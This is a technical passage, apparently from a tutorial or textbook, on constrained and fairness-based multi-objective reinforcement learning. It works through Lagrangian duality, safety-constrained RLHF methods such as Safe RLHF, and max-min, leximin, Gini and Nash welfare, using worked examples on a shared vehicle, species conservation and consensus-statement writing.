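For the two-district vehicle with J1 as the objective and the limit J2 ≥ 0.3, only two corners matter. "Remain" gives a Lagrangian of 1 − 0.3λ and "relocate" gives 0.6λ, so D(λ) is the larger of the two. It is lowest where they are equal, at λ = 10/9, where it takes the value 2/3. This is the best J1 found earlier, and λ is the rate at which the best J1 falls as the limit rises.

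If the program maximizes J1 + J2 instead, the multiplier is 1/9. Stakeholder 2 already has a weight of 1 in that objective, so its total weight is again 10/9.

As we saw earlier, this is the weight at which every point on the Pareto frontier has the same weighted sum. The multiplier therefore gives the rate at which the optimal value changes with the limit, but does not determine the policy. To find the policy, we also have to require that the limit hold with equality, J2 = 0.3.

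Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) give a similar example in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. An agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible in another region between them. The correct multipliers are both 1, which makes all three regions equally rewarding, so every policy ties. They expect such ties to be common. Some deterministic policy is always optimal for the combined reward, so if the limits require randomization, the combined reward must have several optimal policies.

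### Limits that clash

When no policy meets all the limits, duality provides a proof of this. By Farkas's lemma, a classical result on linear inequalities, there are non-negative weights λ_i for which every policy satisfies

Σ_i λ_i J_i < Σ_i λ_i d_i.

These weights are an infeasibility certificate. The demands with positive weights cannot all be met, even if everyone else drops theirs.

In the earlier clash, the vehicle's two stakeholders demand 0.6 and 0.5. Suppose a third stakeholder wants the vehicle on the road for at most 10% of discounted time. The weights 0.9, 1 and 0 certify that the three demands cannot all be met, because they produce the inequality that ruled out the first two. The dual values V(A) = 9 and V(B) = 10 prove that 0.9 J1 + J2 never exceeds 0.9, and anyone can check the four inequalities behind them by hand. The third stakeholder has weight zero, so asking them to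 compromise would not help.

We can find a certificate by solving a program for the smallest amount t by which all the demands must be lowered to be met together. The program's multipliers are the weights, up to scale. For the vehicle, t is about 0.074, so the first two stakeholders could accept returns of 0.526 and 0.426. If training uses the original limits instead, the multipliers on the conflicting demands grow without bound.

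### Why closeness to a reference model removes the tie

Reward models are imperfect, and a language model that pursues a high score too hard can get worse by human standards. RLHF therefore penalizes distance from a reference model, usually the model as it was before this stage of training. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|q) · ln[π(y|q)/π_ref(y|q)],

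where q is the prompt and y runs over the possible responses. The divergence is zero if the two models give every response the same probability, and positive otherwise.

Let r be the helpfulness score of a response and g its safety score. For a given multiplier λ, the model should maximize the expected value of r + λg minus the penalty. To find the solution, define

π_λ(y|q) = π_ref(y|q) · exp[(r + λg)/β] / Z(q),

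where Z(q) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and substituting shows that the objective for any policy π equals

β ln Z(q) − β KL(π‖π_λ).

The first term does not depend on π, and the second is zero only when π = π_λ, so π_λ is the unique best policy. Uniqueness also follows from the penalty, which makes the objective strictly concave in the response probabilities. If two different policies tied for best, their average would score higher than either, which is impossible.

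Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, a full answer with r = 1 and g = 0 and a refusal with r = 0 and g = 1, and the reference model produces each half the time. Without the penalty, requiring g to average at least 0.6 gives a multiplier of exactly 1, and all mixtures of the two responses then score the same. With β = 0.1, the multiplier is 1.04 and the formula gives refusal a probability of 60%, but a multiplier of 1.22 would raise that probability to 90%. So when β is small, the multiplier determines the policy, but it must be very accurate.

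### Safe RLHF

Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, a small open model that gave harmful responses to about half of their test prompts. Crowdworkers ranked responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. They agreed with each other 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on harmlessness, compared with 62% when they gave one overall preference. The researchers used these rankings to train a reward model and a cost model. They also trained the cost model on safety labels so that it would give harmful responses a positive score and harmless ones a negative score.

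The language model was trained to maximize reward minus λ times cost. The multiplier λ rose when the average cost was above the limit and fell when it was below. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) applies the same rule to a newer training algorithm.

After three rounds, the share of harmful responses on the evaluation prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. The model's Elo rating, a score computed from human judges' pairwise comparisons, rose by 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. From the second round on, researchers also attacked the model to find new weaknesses to train on, so the multiplier was not the only cause of the improvement.

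A separate test compared the adjustable multiplier with seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. The extreme weights served one aim at the expense of the other, and even the moderate weights of 1 and 2 did worse than the adjustable multiplier. This shows that a good weight is hard to guess and that training can find one. It does not show that a limit can achieve what no fixed weight can, because in theory the right fixed weight leads to the same policy, and the researchers tried nothing between 2 and 5.

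The researchers first required every response to meet the limit, but this was hard to enforce with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average instead. Very safe responses can then offset harmful ones. The limit also applies to the cost model's scores, and the cost model they used for evaluation classified only 86% of test responses correctly as safe or harmful. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee about how likely the trained model is to meet even the average limit.

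*Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues, 2025) partly fixes the problem with averages by limiting the average over the worst share of discounted time, so good moments can no longer fully offset bad ones. The resulting optimization problem is non-convex, but for any fixed cut-off between good and bad rewards it is again an ordinary constrained MDP.

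### Duality when the policy is a neural network

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that optimizing over multipliers in the Lagrangian dual gives the same optimal value as the constrained problem if any policy is allowed, rewards are bounded and Slater's condition holds. The result covers continuous states and actions. It does not require returns to be concave in a policy's action probabilities, and they generally aren't, let alone in a neural network's parameters.

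To prove strong duality, let P(ξ) be the best J_0 after every limit i is tightened by ξ_i. Averaging the occupancy measures of the best policies for two different tightenings gives the occupancy measure of a policy that satisfies the average of the two tightenings. That policy's J_0 is the average of the two best values, so P is concave. Together with Slater's condition, this implies strong duality.

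A neural network cannot represent every policy exactly. Suppose it can approximate any policy so that in each state the errors in the action probabilities add up to at most ε. If rewards are between 0 and 1, the dual value then falls short of the true optimum by at most

(1 + Σ_i λ_i) · ε/(1−γ),

where the λ_i are the multipliers for slightly tighter limits. Paternain and colleagues conclude that there is "almost" no price to pay for using a network. That depends on ε being small compared with 1−γ. For the vehicle, an ε of 0.01 gives a bound of 0.21, which is almost a third of the best J1. Paternain and colleagues also note that many networks in use output only the mean and perhaps the variance of an action, and so cannot approximate every policy.

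*ConstrainedSQL* (2025), which trains language models to write database queries, finds the same dependence on what the network can represent. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) shows with a small example that uncertain transition probabilities can also create a duality gap. This second problem does not arise in text generation because the transitions are known.

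### Why training oscillates

Training can fail to settle on the right policy even when the duality gap is zero. Suppose the vehicle's controller always uses the best policy for the current multiplier, and λ changes after each round by a tenth of the shortfall in J2. While λ is below 10/9, the vehicle remains in A, stakeholder 2 gets nothing, and λ rises by 0.03 per round. Once λ passes 10/9, the vehicle relocates, stakeholder 2 gets 0.9, and λ falls by 0.06. Training soon cycles through two rounds of "remain" and one of "relocate".

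The average of the occupancy measures over a cycle is exactly the optimal solution, but the latest policy gives one of the two stakeholders nothing, no matter when training stops.

The KL penalty removes the sudden jump between policies, but oscillation can also come from updating the policy and the multiplier together. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) illustrates this with a game in which one player chooses u to maximize uv and the other chooses v to minimize it. The solution is u = v = 0. If both players take gradient steps of size α at the same time, each step multiplies their distance from the solution by √(1+α²), so they spiral outwards. The average of the steps may still converge, but developers release the last model, not an average of all the models from training.

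Li, Ju and Shroff propose "optimistic" updates, which use a prediction of the next gradient to damp the rotation. They prove that the last policy converges to the optimum if the method can choose any response probabilities. For neural networks, they prove only that it ends up near the optimum, at a distance that depends on estimation errors and on what the network can represent.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues make use of the switching. Their controller keeps updating the multipliers after training, so it changes policy whenever one requirement falls behind. In a simulation with four regions to monitor, all 100 runs met the requirements over 200,000 steps. The method suits a patrol robot, whose requirements concern long-run averages, but is less suitable for the vehicle, whose stakeholders value early steps more than later ones.

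### Computing the multiplier before training

Because the best policy for a given multiplier has a closed form, the multiplier can be found without training the language model at all. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, substitute the formula for π_λ into the Lagrangian. For a minimum safety score d this gives

D(λ) = β · E_q[ ln E_{y∼π_ref} exp((r + λ(g − d))/β) ].

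This is a convex function of λ that depends only on responses from the reference model. Its slope at λ is the amount by which π_λ exceeds the safety limit, so the function is lowest where the limit is exactly met, or at λ = 0 if the limit isn't binding. Developers can score a sample of the reference model's responses, find the λ that minimizes the function, and then train the language model once with the combined reward r + λg.

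Huang and colleagues tested this on the Alpaca model, using 128 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and the scoring models from Safe RLHF. They computed multipliers for eight safety margins and fine-tuned a model with each. Measured safety improved about as much as predicted. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, their models were the safest at any given level of helpfulness among the methods compared. However, the comparison used the first-round Safe RLHF model and left out the much safer third-round one.

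The sample has to be large enough to contain safe responses that the reference model rarely gives. About 600 prompts were enough, but with fewer than about 100 responses per prompt, the estimated multiplier was too high, especially for strict limits. Errors in the safety model also affect the result, but Huang and colleagues prove that the true shortfall from the limit is at most proportional to those errors.

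Later work applies the limit at other stages. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) also reduces the problem to a search for one multiplier, but applies the limit when the model answers. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) imposes limits while the model is still writing the response, using the prompt and the partial text as the state. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) requires every policy run during training to meet the limits, including those run only to collect feedback. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) replaces single responses with continuing conversations, which brings back the discount factor, and proves convergence without fitting a reward model.

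The evidence has changed less than the methods. In August 2026, *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* still used Safe RLHF's objective and 7-billion-parameter scoring models for its language-model test. Such results show how well a method meets a limit on those scores, but they are weaker evidence of whether people would find the responses safe.

### Have stakeholders chosen weights without knowing it?

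If each limit acts as a weight, stakeholders who negotiate over limits are also deciding how much each of them counts. Paternain and colleagues show that limits and weights trace out the same Pareto frontier, which supports this reading. A stakeholder who agrees to a minimum of 0.3 might have objected to the statement "your return counts 1.11 times as much as mine".

But the weight does not fully describe what they agreed to. On the vehicle's frontier, minimums of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.8 for stakeholder 2 all have the multiplier 10/9 but lead to very different returns.

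The weight also depends on facts that the stakeholders may not know when they negotiate. If the drive from A to B took two steps instead of one, "relocate" would give stakeholder 2 a return of 0.81, and the multiplier for any minimum between 0 and 0.81 would rise to 1/0.81, or about 1.23. Stakeholder 2 would still get 0.3 under a limit of 0.3, but would get nothing under a fixed weight of 10/9 because the vehicle would never leave A. Stakeholders who care about what they receive therefore have good reason to negotiate over limits rather than weights.

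The objection is more convincing when applied to the losses a limit imposes on others. Because P is concave, the multiplier never falls as a limit gets tighter, and on a curved frontier it rises. The stakeholder who demands the most can therefore end up with the largest weight, and stakeholders cannot tell from the size of the demand how much everyone else would lose. Planners can address this by calculating the multipliers for the proposed limits and showing them to the stakeholders before anyone agrees. In Safe RLHF, the crowdworkers judged which responses were more harmful, but the researchers set the limit, and with it the rate at which the model gives up helpfulness for safety.

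## Conserving two species: max-min, leximin and Gini welfare

Sea otters eat northern abalone, a type of sea snail, and both species are endangered, so helping the otters can wipe out the abalone. In *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning*, Siddique, Weng and Zimmer (2020) used this conflict to test whether a program can learn to treat several parties fairly. They adapted a model by Iadine Chadès, Janelle Curtis and Tara Martin in which a conservation agency has five options: introduce otters, enforce the ban on abalone poaching, remove otters, divide its effort between enforcement and removal, or do nothing. The two species are the parties, and each one's reward measures its abundance.

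The agency could set a minimum for each species and solve a constrained MDP, but it would first have to know which minimums are realistic. Max-min, leximin and generalized Gini welfare need no minimums. All three depend only on the sizes of the returns, not on which species receives them, so they assume that the returns are comparable. A later case examines this assumption.

### Max-min welfare

Max-min welfare is the smallest of the stakeholders' returns. It is concave in the occupancy measure but not linear. One extra variable t turns its maximization into a linear program:

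maximize t

subject to t ≤ J_i for every stakeholder i, the flow constraints and x(s,a) ≥ 0.

The constraints keep t at or below every return, so its largest possible value is the best smallest return.

For the two-district vehicle, the Pareto frontier J2 = 0.9(1 − J1) meets the line J1 = J2 where both equal 0.9/1.9, or 0.474. The solution has x(A,stay) = x(B,stay) = 0.474 and x(A,move) = 0.053. By the division formula, the vehicle leaves A with probability 0.053/0.526 = 0.1 at each step and stays in B once it arrives.

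Chadès, Curtis and Martin instead took the minimum at each step, so their model has a single reward, the smaller of the two species' rewards at that step. This leaves an ordinary MDP but gives no credit for taking turns. On every step of the vehicle's journey at least one stakeholder gets zero reward, so the smaller reward is always zero and all policies tie. The stepwise minimum makes more sense for species that must both survive every year than for districts that share a vehicle.

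*On Finding Compromise Solutions in Multiobjective Markov Decision Processes* (Perny and Weng, 2010) uses the same extra variable to minimize the largest weighted shortfall of any objective from its best value. On 100 random navigation problems, this program always gave a balanced compromise, while a weighted sum usually gave a poor one.

*Fairness in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision-Making* (Zhang and Shah, 2014) applied a max-min program to a factory line whose slowest work cell limits its output. The controller moves shared resources between neighbouring cells. With four cells and 20 units of resource, maximizing the sum of returns gave the cells between 117 and 444. The max-min program gave each cell 251, and the total was only 3% lower. Every cell also did better than it would have if the cells had kept their own resources.

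Max-min welfare can also be described as a game in which one player chooses a policy and an opponent chooses the probability that each stakeholder's return counts. The opponent's best probabilities are the multipliers of the constraints t ≤ J_i, which add up to 1. For the vehicle, they are 0.474 for stakeholder 1 and 0.526 for stakeholder 2. When the probabilities are fixed, the first player's problem is an ordinary MDP with a weighted reward, so an algorithm can start with a few policies and add better responses as it finds them. With some further approximations, the algorithm took 35 seconds on the factory problem instead of 22 minutes, and the worst-off cell's return was 4% lower.

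The solution to the game is a mixture of deterministic policies. Zhang and Shah's formula turns it into a single policy by averaging the action probabilities in each state, but only averaging the occupancy measures preserves the returns, as the first section showed. For the vehicle, their formula would give stakeholder 1 a return of 0.08 instead of 0.474.

### Losses that max-min leaves

Suppose a third stakeholder receives a reward of 0.2 on every step, whatever the vehicle does. The smallest return then cannot exceed 0.2, so every policy that gives the other two at least 0.2 is max-min optimal. For example, choosing at random whether to stay or move in both districts gives them 0.275 and 0.225. Both could receive much more under other policies, but max-min welfare would still be 0.2.

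Zhang and Shah avoid such waste by adding a very small multiple of the average return to the objective. If another policy gave someone more and nobody less, it would score higher, so the solution is always Pareto optimal. It can still be lopsided, because the added term selects the max-min solution with the largest total.

Leximin is stricter. It first maximizes the smallest return, then the second smallest without lowering the first, and so on. The three rules give these results in the example:

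| Rule | J1 | J2 | J3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max-min (one of many solutions) | 0.275 | 0.225 | 0.2 |
| Max-min plus a tiny share of the average | 0.778 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Leximin | 0.474 | 0.474 | 0.2 |

### Leximin as a sequence of linear programs

The first round of leximin is the max-min program, whose optimal value is t₁. If a stakeholder cannot get more than t₁ in any optimal solution, we fix that stakeholder's return at t₁. We then maximize the smallest return among the others, and repeat until every return is fixed.

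Deciding whom to fix is the difficult part. In the first round of the example, a solver might return (0.2, 0.72, 0.2). Stakeholders 1 and 3 both have 0.2, but only stakeholder 3 has to stay there. If we fixed both, the second round could not improve on 0.72 for stakeholder 2, and we would miss the leximin solution. *Fair integer programming under dichotomous and cardinal preferences* (2023) warns of this mistake and avoids it by solving a further program for each remaining person to check whether that person could get more. According to *Leximax Approximations and Representative Cohort Selection* (2022), an approach of this kind needs about n² linear programs for n groups.

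The multipliers provide a cheaper test, which *Equitable Core Imputations for Max-Flow, MST and b-Matching Games* (2024) applies to a different set of problems. Let λ_i be the optimal multiplier of t ≤ J_i. By duality, every policy satisfies

Σ_i λ_i J_i ≤ t₁.

The multipliers sum to 1, so the left side is a weighted average of the returns. An optimal policy gives everyone at least t₁, so its weighted average is at least t₁ and must equal it. Therefore, in every optimal solution, J_i = t₁ for every stakeholder with a positive multiplier, and we can fix those returns. In the example, λ₃ is 1 and the other two multipliers are zero, so we fix only stakeholder 3's return.

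The multipliers add up to 1, so at least one is positive. The same argument works in later rounds, with the fixed returns as extra constraints. Each round therefore fixes at least one stakeholder's return, and leximin takes at most n linear programs. The test can miss a stakeholder whose return can't be raised further but whose multiplier is zero. The next round then gives the same value, and a later round fixes that stakeholder's return.

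A more basic objection to max-min and leximin is that both allow any loss to the better-off for the smallest gain to the worst-off. Suppose stakeholder 2 received 0.01 instead of 1 for each step in B. The max-min policy would still send the vehicle there, and each stakeholder would get about 0.009. Stakeholder 1 would lose over 99% of what "remain" provides so that stakeholder 2 could gain less than 0.01. Many people who care about equality would reject that trade.

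### The transfer principle and Gini welfare

A weaker idea of fairness is the transfer principle, also called the Pigou–Dalton principle. Under it, moving some reward from a better-off person to a worse-off one is an improvement if the amount is smaller than the gap between them and the total stays the same. Perny, Weng and colleagues (2013) illustrate it in *Approximation of Lorenz-Optimal Solutions in Multiobjective Markov Decision Processes*. A transfer of 4 turns (14, 6) into (10, 10), so (10, 10) is better. The principle also ranks (11, 11) above (12, 9), which has a smaller total, because a transfer of 1 turns (12, 9) into (11, 10), and raising the second return to 11 then hurts nobody.

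A sequence of transfers and improvements leads from one set of returns to another exactly when L_k, the sum of the k smallest returns, is at least as large in the second set for every k and larger for some k. Economists call this relation Lorenz dominance. For (12, 9) the sums are L₁ = 9 and L₂ = 21, and for (11, 11) they are 11 and 22, so (11, 11) dominates (12, 9).

Lorenz dominance does not determine what the vehicle should do. "Remain" has the sums (0, 1), and the equal split has (0.474, 0.947). The equal split is better for the worst-off stakeholder but has a smaller total, because driving takes time. To choose between them, we must decide how much loss is acceptable when we transfer reward from one person to another.

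Generalized Gini welfare, which John Weymark proposed in 1981, makes that decision through a set of weights. Sort the returns so that J₍₁₎ is the smallest and J₍ₙ₎ the largest. Then

G(J) = w₁J₍₁₎ + w₂J₍₂₎ + … + wₙJ₍ₙ₎, with w₁ > w₂ > … > wₙ > 0.

The smallest return has the largest weight, so a transfer to a worse-off person raises G. All the weights are positive, so raising anyone's return raises G. G approaches an ordinary sum as the weights become equal, max-min when nearly all the weight is on the smallest return, and leximin when each weight is far larger than the next.

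On the vehicle's frontier, stakeholder 2 gains 0.9 for each unit that stakeholder 1 gives up. While stakeholder 2 is worse off, this exchange raises G if 0.9w₁ > w₂, which is the same as w₁/w₂ > 10/9. In that case, the best policy gives each stakeholder 0.474. If the ratio is below 10/9, the best returns are (1, 0). If it is exactly 10/9, both of these points and every frontier point between them are optimal.

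The result is very sensitive to the weights near that ratio. Weights of 0.53 and 0.47 divide the vehicle's time equally, while weights of 0.52 and 0.48 leave stakeholder 2 with nothing, although both pairs seem to reflect a mild preference for equality. G is linear while the ranking of the returns stays the same, so on a straight frontier its maximum is at an endpoint or at the point where the ranking changes. Nash welfare, the next case, is curved, and its optimum does not jump in this way.

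### A compact program for Gini welfare

G is concave even though it sorts the returns, because it is the minimum of n! linear functions, one for each ordering of the weights. Each ordering gives a weighted sum of the stakeholders' returns, and the smallest sum pairs larger weights with smaller returns, as G does. We can therefore maximize G by maximizing z subject to n! constraints, each keeping z at or below one of the weighted sums. The number of constraints grows from two with two stakeholders to about 21 trillion with 16.

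Ogryczak and Śliwiński (2003), in *On solving linear programs with the ordered weighted averaging objective*, found a much smaller program based on the sums L_k. The k-th smallest return is L_k − L_{k−1}, with L₀ = 0. Substituting this into G and collecting terms gives

G = (w₁ − w₂)L₁ + (w₂ − w₃)L₂ + … + (wₙ₋₁ − wₙ)Lₙ₋₁ + wₙLₙ.

The weights are positive and decreasing, so every coefficient is positive, and maximizing G pushes all the sums upwards. With two stakeholders, G is (w₁ − w₂) times the smaller return plus w₂ times the total, so it combines max-min welfare with the ordinary sum.

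It remains to express L_k in linear form. For any number r,

k·r − Σ_i max(r − J_i, 0) ≤ L_k.

Dropping every term except those of the k smallest returns cannot lower the left side, because the dropped terms are subtracted and never negative. Replacing max(r − J_i, 0) with r − J_i in the remaining terms cannot lower it either. The result is k·r − (k·r − L_k) = L_k, so the original left side is at most L_k. If r equals the k-th smallest return, neither step changes the value, so L_k is the largest value the left side can take.

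Let v_k = w_k − w_{k+1} for k < n, and vₙ = wₙ. With a variable r_k for each sum and a variable d_ik for each shortfall, the whole problem becomes

maximize Σ_k v_k · (k·r_k − Σ_i d_ik)

subject to d_ik ≥ r_k − J_i, d_ik ≥ 0, the flow constraints and x(s,a) ≥ 0.

This adds n² + n variables and n² constraints, apart from non-negativity. For 16 stakeholders that means 256 constraints instead of 21 trillion.

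The larger program is easier to solve than its size suggests, because a solver can start with a few of its constraints and add others only when a solution violates them. Sorting the current returns shows which one to add. Ogryczak and Śliwiński compared the two approaches on random investment problems, using a 200 MHz computer. With 5 decision variables and 200 objectives, the larger program took half a second, while the compact one exceeded the 500-second limit. With 200 variables and 40 objectives, the compact one was faster, at 17 seconds against 29, and more reliable. An MDP usually has far more state-action pairs than stakeholders, which favours the compact version.

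The same sums provide another way to compute leximin. The planner maximizes L₁, then maximizes L₂ while keeping L₁ at its best value, and so on up to Lₙ. This takes n programs and does not require a test to decide whom to fix. It also works when the feasible set is not convex, for example if the planner allows only deterministic policies. *Leximin Approximation* (2023) adapts the method to problems that a solver can handle only approximately.

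Researchers applied linear programs of this type to MDPs well before the otter study. *On Minimizing Ordered Weighted Regrets in Multiobjective Markov Decision Processes* (Ogryczak, Perny and Weng, 2011) applies sorted weights to regrets, the amounts by which stakeholders fall short of their own best returns. *A Compromise Programming Approach to Multiobjective Markov Decision Processes* (2013), by the same three researchers, allows the objectives to differ in importance and tests its program on robot navigation and inventory management.

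### Why a fair policy can look unfair later

In both papers, the best policy depends on where the process starts. With a single reward function, some policy is best from every state at once. This follows from Bellman's principle of optimality, by which the rest of an optimal plan is itself optimal from whatever state the plan has reached. Value iteration depends on that principle, which fails for the fairness rules in this section.

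Suppose the vehicle follows the max-min policy and has just arrived in B. Under this policy it stays there forever, so the returns from this point on are (0, 1). A manager who takes over at that moment might think the policy very unfair. If she solved the max-min program again with B as the starting state, the vehicle would leave B with probability 0.1 at each step and then stay in A, for returns of 0.474 each.

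Siddique and colleagues give an example with three states, two users, no randomness, and Gini weights of 5/9 and 4/9. The best plan from the first state chooses "up" there and "up" again in the second state. But when starting in the second state, "down" is better.

The later paper *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and Cao, 2026) gives a numerical example of how this can happen. Two users have so far received 10 and 0. The controller can finish by giving them (0, 10) or (5, 5), and the Gini weights are 0.8 and 0.2. If only future rewards count, (5, 5) scores 5 and (0, 10) scores 2. If past rewards count too, (5, 5) brings the totals to (15, 5), which scores 7, and (0, 10) brings them to (10, 10), which scores 10. An action that looks unfair on its own can therefore make up for a user's low past rewards.

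Replanning can do harm. If the vehicle's controller solved the max-min program again after each arrival, the vehicle would leave whichever district it was in with probability 0.1 at every step. The returns from A would then be (0.61, 0.29) instead of (0.474, 0.474). Each new plan is fair from its own starting point, but the vehicle wastes time on the road, and stakeholder 2 receives more than a third less than under the first plan. Stakeholders who agree on a fair policy should therefore also agree on what would justify reopening it. A change in the facts would be a good reason, but the vehicle's arrival in B would not, because everyone expected it.

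Keeping track of past rewards resolves the conflict in a deterministic process, but is not enough in a random one. If the vehicle happens to leave A on its first step, stakeholder 1 has received nothing, and a controller that tracked past rewards might send the vehicle back. The original policy keeps it in B because stakeholder 1 does better in other possible runs. Whether that reason is adequate depends on whether fairness concerns average or actual outcomes, a question discussed in the case of the spare buses.

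The starting state matters less for long-run averages, because the first few steps no longer count. Siddique and colleagues state that if the controller can travel between all the states that matter in the long run, some memoryless policy is optimal and gives the same averages from every start. In the vehicle example, memoryless policies can only come close to the optimum. If the vehicle switches districts with probability p at each step, each stakeholder's average is (1 − p)/2, which approaches 0.5 as p shrinks to 0. But at p = 0 the vehicle never leaves A.

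### Otters, traffic lights and data centres

A linear program needs the transition probabilities. Siddique and colleagues wanted methods that could learn from a simulator instead, even when a model has too many states to list in a table. They modified DQN, A2C and PPO, three reinforcement learning algorithms that were standard in 2020, and compared each with its original version, which maximizes the sum or average of the rewards.

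The modified A2C and PPO estimate every stakeholder's return, sort the estimates, give the largest weight to the smallest return, and adjust the neural network to raise the weighted sum. DQN estimates the future returns that follow each action and picks the action with the highest Gini welfare, so it learns only deterministic policies. It also maximizes the average Gini welfare over possible next states, which is at most the Gini welfare of the average returns, so its target is a lower bound on the real objective.

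| Test | Stakeholders | What the controller decides | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species conservation | 2 species | which of five measures to take | scaled abundance |
| Traffic lights | 4 directions at one junction | which lanes get a green light | minus the waiting time |
| Data centre | 16 computers | how much bandwidth each one gets | bandwidth, less a penalty for long queues |

The researchers averaged the results over 50 runs for the first two tests and 20 for the third, which used only A2C and PPO. Each Gini weight was half the one before. With two species, a transfer from the better-off to the worse-off therefore raises welfare as long as less than half of it is lost. With 16 computers, the worst-off one counts 32,768 times as much as the best-off, which is close to leximin.

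In all three tests, the modified algorithms reached higher Gini welfare than the originals and spread the rewards more evenly, though the totals were usually somewhat lower. In the conservation test, the standard algorithms produced more animals overall but very unequal densities, while the modified ones raised the density of the scarcer species. Weights that fell by a factor of ten instead of two led to similar conclusions. At the junction, the modified PPO had the highest Gini welfare, and a fixed light schedule had the lowest, even though the researchers had tuned its timing. Raising the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.99999 made little difference.

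The modified algorithms trained on Gini welfare, so their higher scores mainly show that the training worked. The comparison does not show how close they came to the best possible policy. For the otters and abalone, a small linear program could have given a rough answer. The controller uses 21 levels of otters and 39 of abalone, which makes 819 combinations and, with five actions, 4,095 occupancies. The answer would be approximate because the simulator also tracks ten age groups of abalone that the controller does not observe, and because someone would have to estimate the transition probabilities from simulated runs.

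### One network for many weights

The 2020 algorithms need the Gini weights before training starts, but different users may want different weights. Siddique, Li and Cao train a single network that takes the weights as an input, so users can choose them after training. The first of their three versions learns deterministic policies based on the current state, the second also tracks the rewards each user has received so far, and the third adds randomization.

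They tested their algorithms on the otters and abalone again and on two new problems, gathering three kinds of resources on a grid and advertising seven products in an online shop. With five runs per method, their algorithms had higher Gini welfare than three existing methods that also learn many policies at once. They also measured hypervolume, the volume of return vectors that the learned policies match or exceed, counted from a worst-case point. In the conservation test, it was 22,000 for the first version, 23,000 for the second and 29,000 for the third. The best existing method reached 28,000, and the third version's lead over it was within the variation between runs.

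The paper credits much of the improvement to memory, and states that a policy with memory can achieve higher welfare than any policy without it. Its proof shows only that the best policy with memory does at least as well as the best one without. If G applies to expected returns and randomization is allowed, memory cannot increase welfare, because every policy with memory has the same occupancy measure as some memoryless policy, and so the same expected returns (see the first section). Siddique, Weng and Zimmer had themselves proved this for Gini welfare in 2020.

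Memory can still help a controller that does not randomize. Without memory, every deterministic policy for the vehicle leaves at least one stakeholder with nothing. With a clock, the vehicle can stay in A for six steps and then move to B and stay there, which gives returns of 0.469 and 0.478, almost the same as those of the best randomized policy. The first two versions of the 2026 algorithm choose actions deterministically, so the second may do better partly because its memory makes up for the lack of randomization.

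## Writing a consensus statement: Nash welfare

Members of a group who want to publish a joint statement often disagree about what it should say. The Habermas Machine (Google DeepMind, 2024) uses a language model to write several candidate statements, then picks one through a voting procedure. In *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, Blair and Larson (2025) object that the language model still determines which statements the group can choose from. They treat writing as an MDP in which each participant has a reward function, so that fairness affects the choice of every word. One of their methods assigns probabilities to the possible texts to maximize Nash welfare, the product of the participants' gains.

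### The Nash program

The mathematician John Nash proposed this product in 1950 as a solution to bargaining problems. Each stakeholder i has a fallback d_i, the return that i gets if the parties reach no agreement. Many papers, including *S2T-RLHF* (2026), call it the disagreement point. Nash welfare is

(J₁ − d₁) · (J₂ − d₂) · … · (Jₙ − dₙ),

and only policies that give everyone at least their fallback are eligible.

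The product is not concave in the occupancy measure. If two stakeholders always had the same return J and no fallback, it would be J², which curves upwards. Taking logarithms solves the problem. A larger product has a larger logarithm, so the best policy stays the same, and the program becomes

maximize Σ_i log(J_i − d_i)

subject to the flow constraints and x(s,a) ≥ 0.

Each J_i is linear in x and the logarithm is concave, so the objective is a sum of concave functions and the program is convex.

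For the two-district vehicle with fallbacks of zero, the product on the Pareto frontier is J1 · 0.9(1 − J1), which is largest at J1 = 0.5. The returns are then (0.5, 0.45), so each stakeholder gets half the return they would get with the vehicle to themselves. Averaging the occupancy measures of "remain" and "relocate" in the first section gave the same policy.

If stakeholder 1 can get a return of 0.2 without any agreement, perhaps by hiring a taxi, the product becomes (J1 − 0.2) · 0.9(1 − J1), and the returns that maximize it move to (0.6, 0.36). On a straight frontier with two stakeholders, each gets their fallback return plus half of the most they could gain while the other stays at their own fallback.

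The slope of log J_i is 1/J_i, so near the optimum the program acts like a weighted sum with weights 1/J_i. For the vehicle with zero fallbacks, these weights are 2 and 2.22, a ratio of 10/9, as in the language-model case. Fixed weights in that ratio left all frontier points tied, but the curvature of the logarithm makes (0.5, 0.45) the unique optimum.

### Everyone keeps at least 1/n

Let π* be the Nash policy with zero fallbacks, and suppose that all returns are non-negative and that π* gives everyone a positive return. Take any other policy π and move the occupancy measure a small fraction ε of the way from π* to π. Returns are linear in the occupancy measure, so stakeholder i's return becomes J_i(π*) + ε(J_i(π) − J_i(π*)). At ε = 0 the sum of logarithms changes at the rate

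Σ_i (J_i(π) − J_i(π*)) / J_i(π*).

This rate cannot be positive, because π* is already the best policy. Each term equals J_i(π)/J_i(π*) − 1, so

Σ_i J_i(π)/J_i(π*) ≤ n, for every policy π.

Network engineers call this condition proportional fairness. If the controller switches from the Nash policy to any other, the stakeholders' percentage gains and losses add up to zero or less. For example, switching the vehicle to its max-min policy raises stakeholder 2's return by 5.3% and lowers stakeholder 1's by 5.3%.

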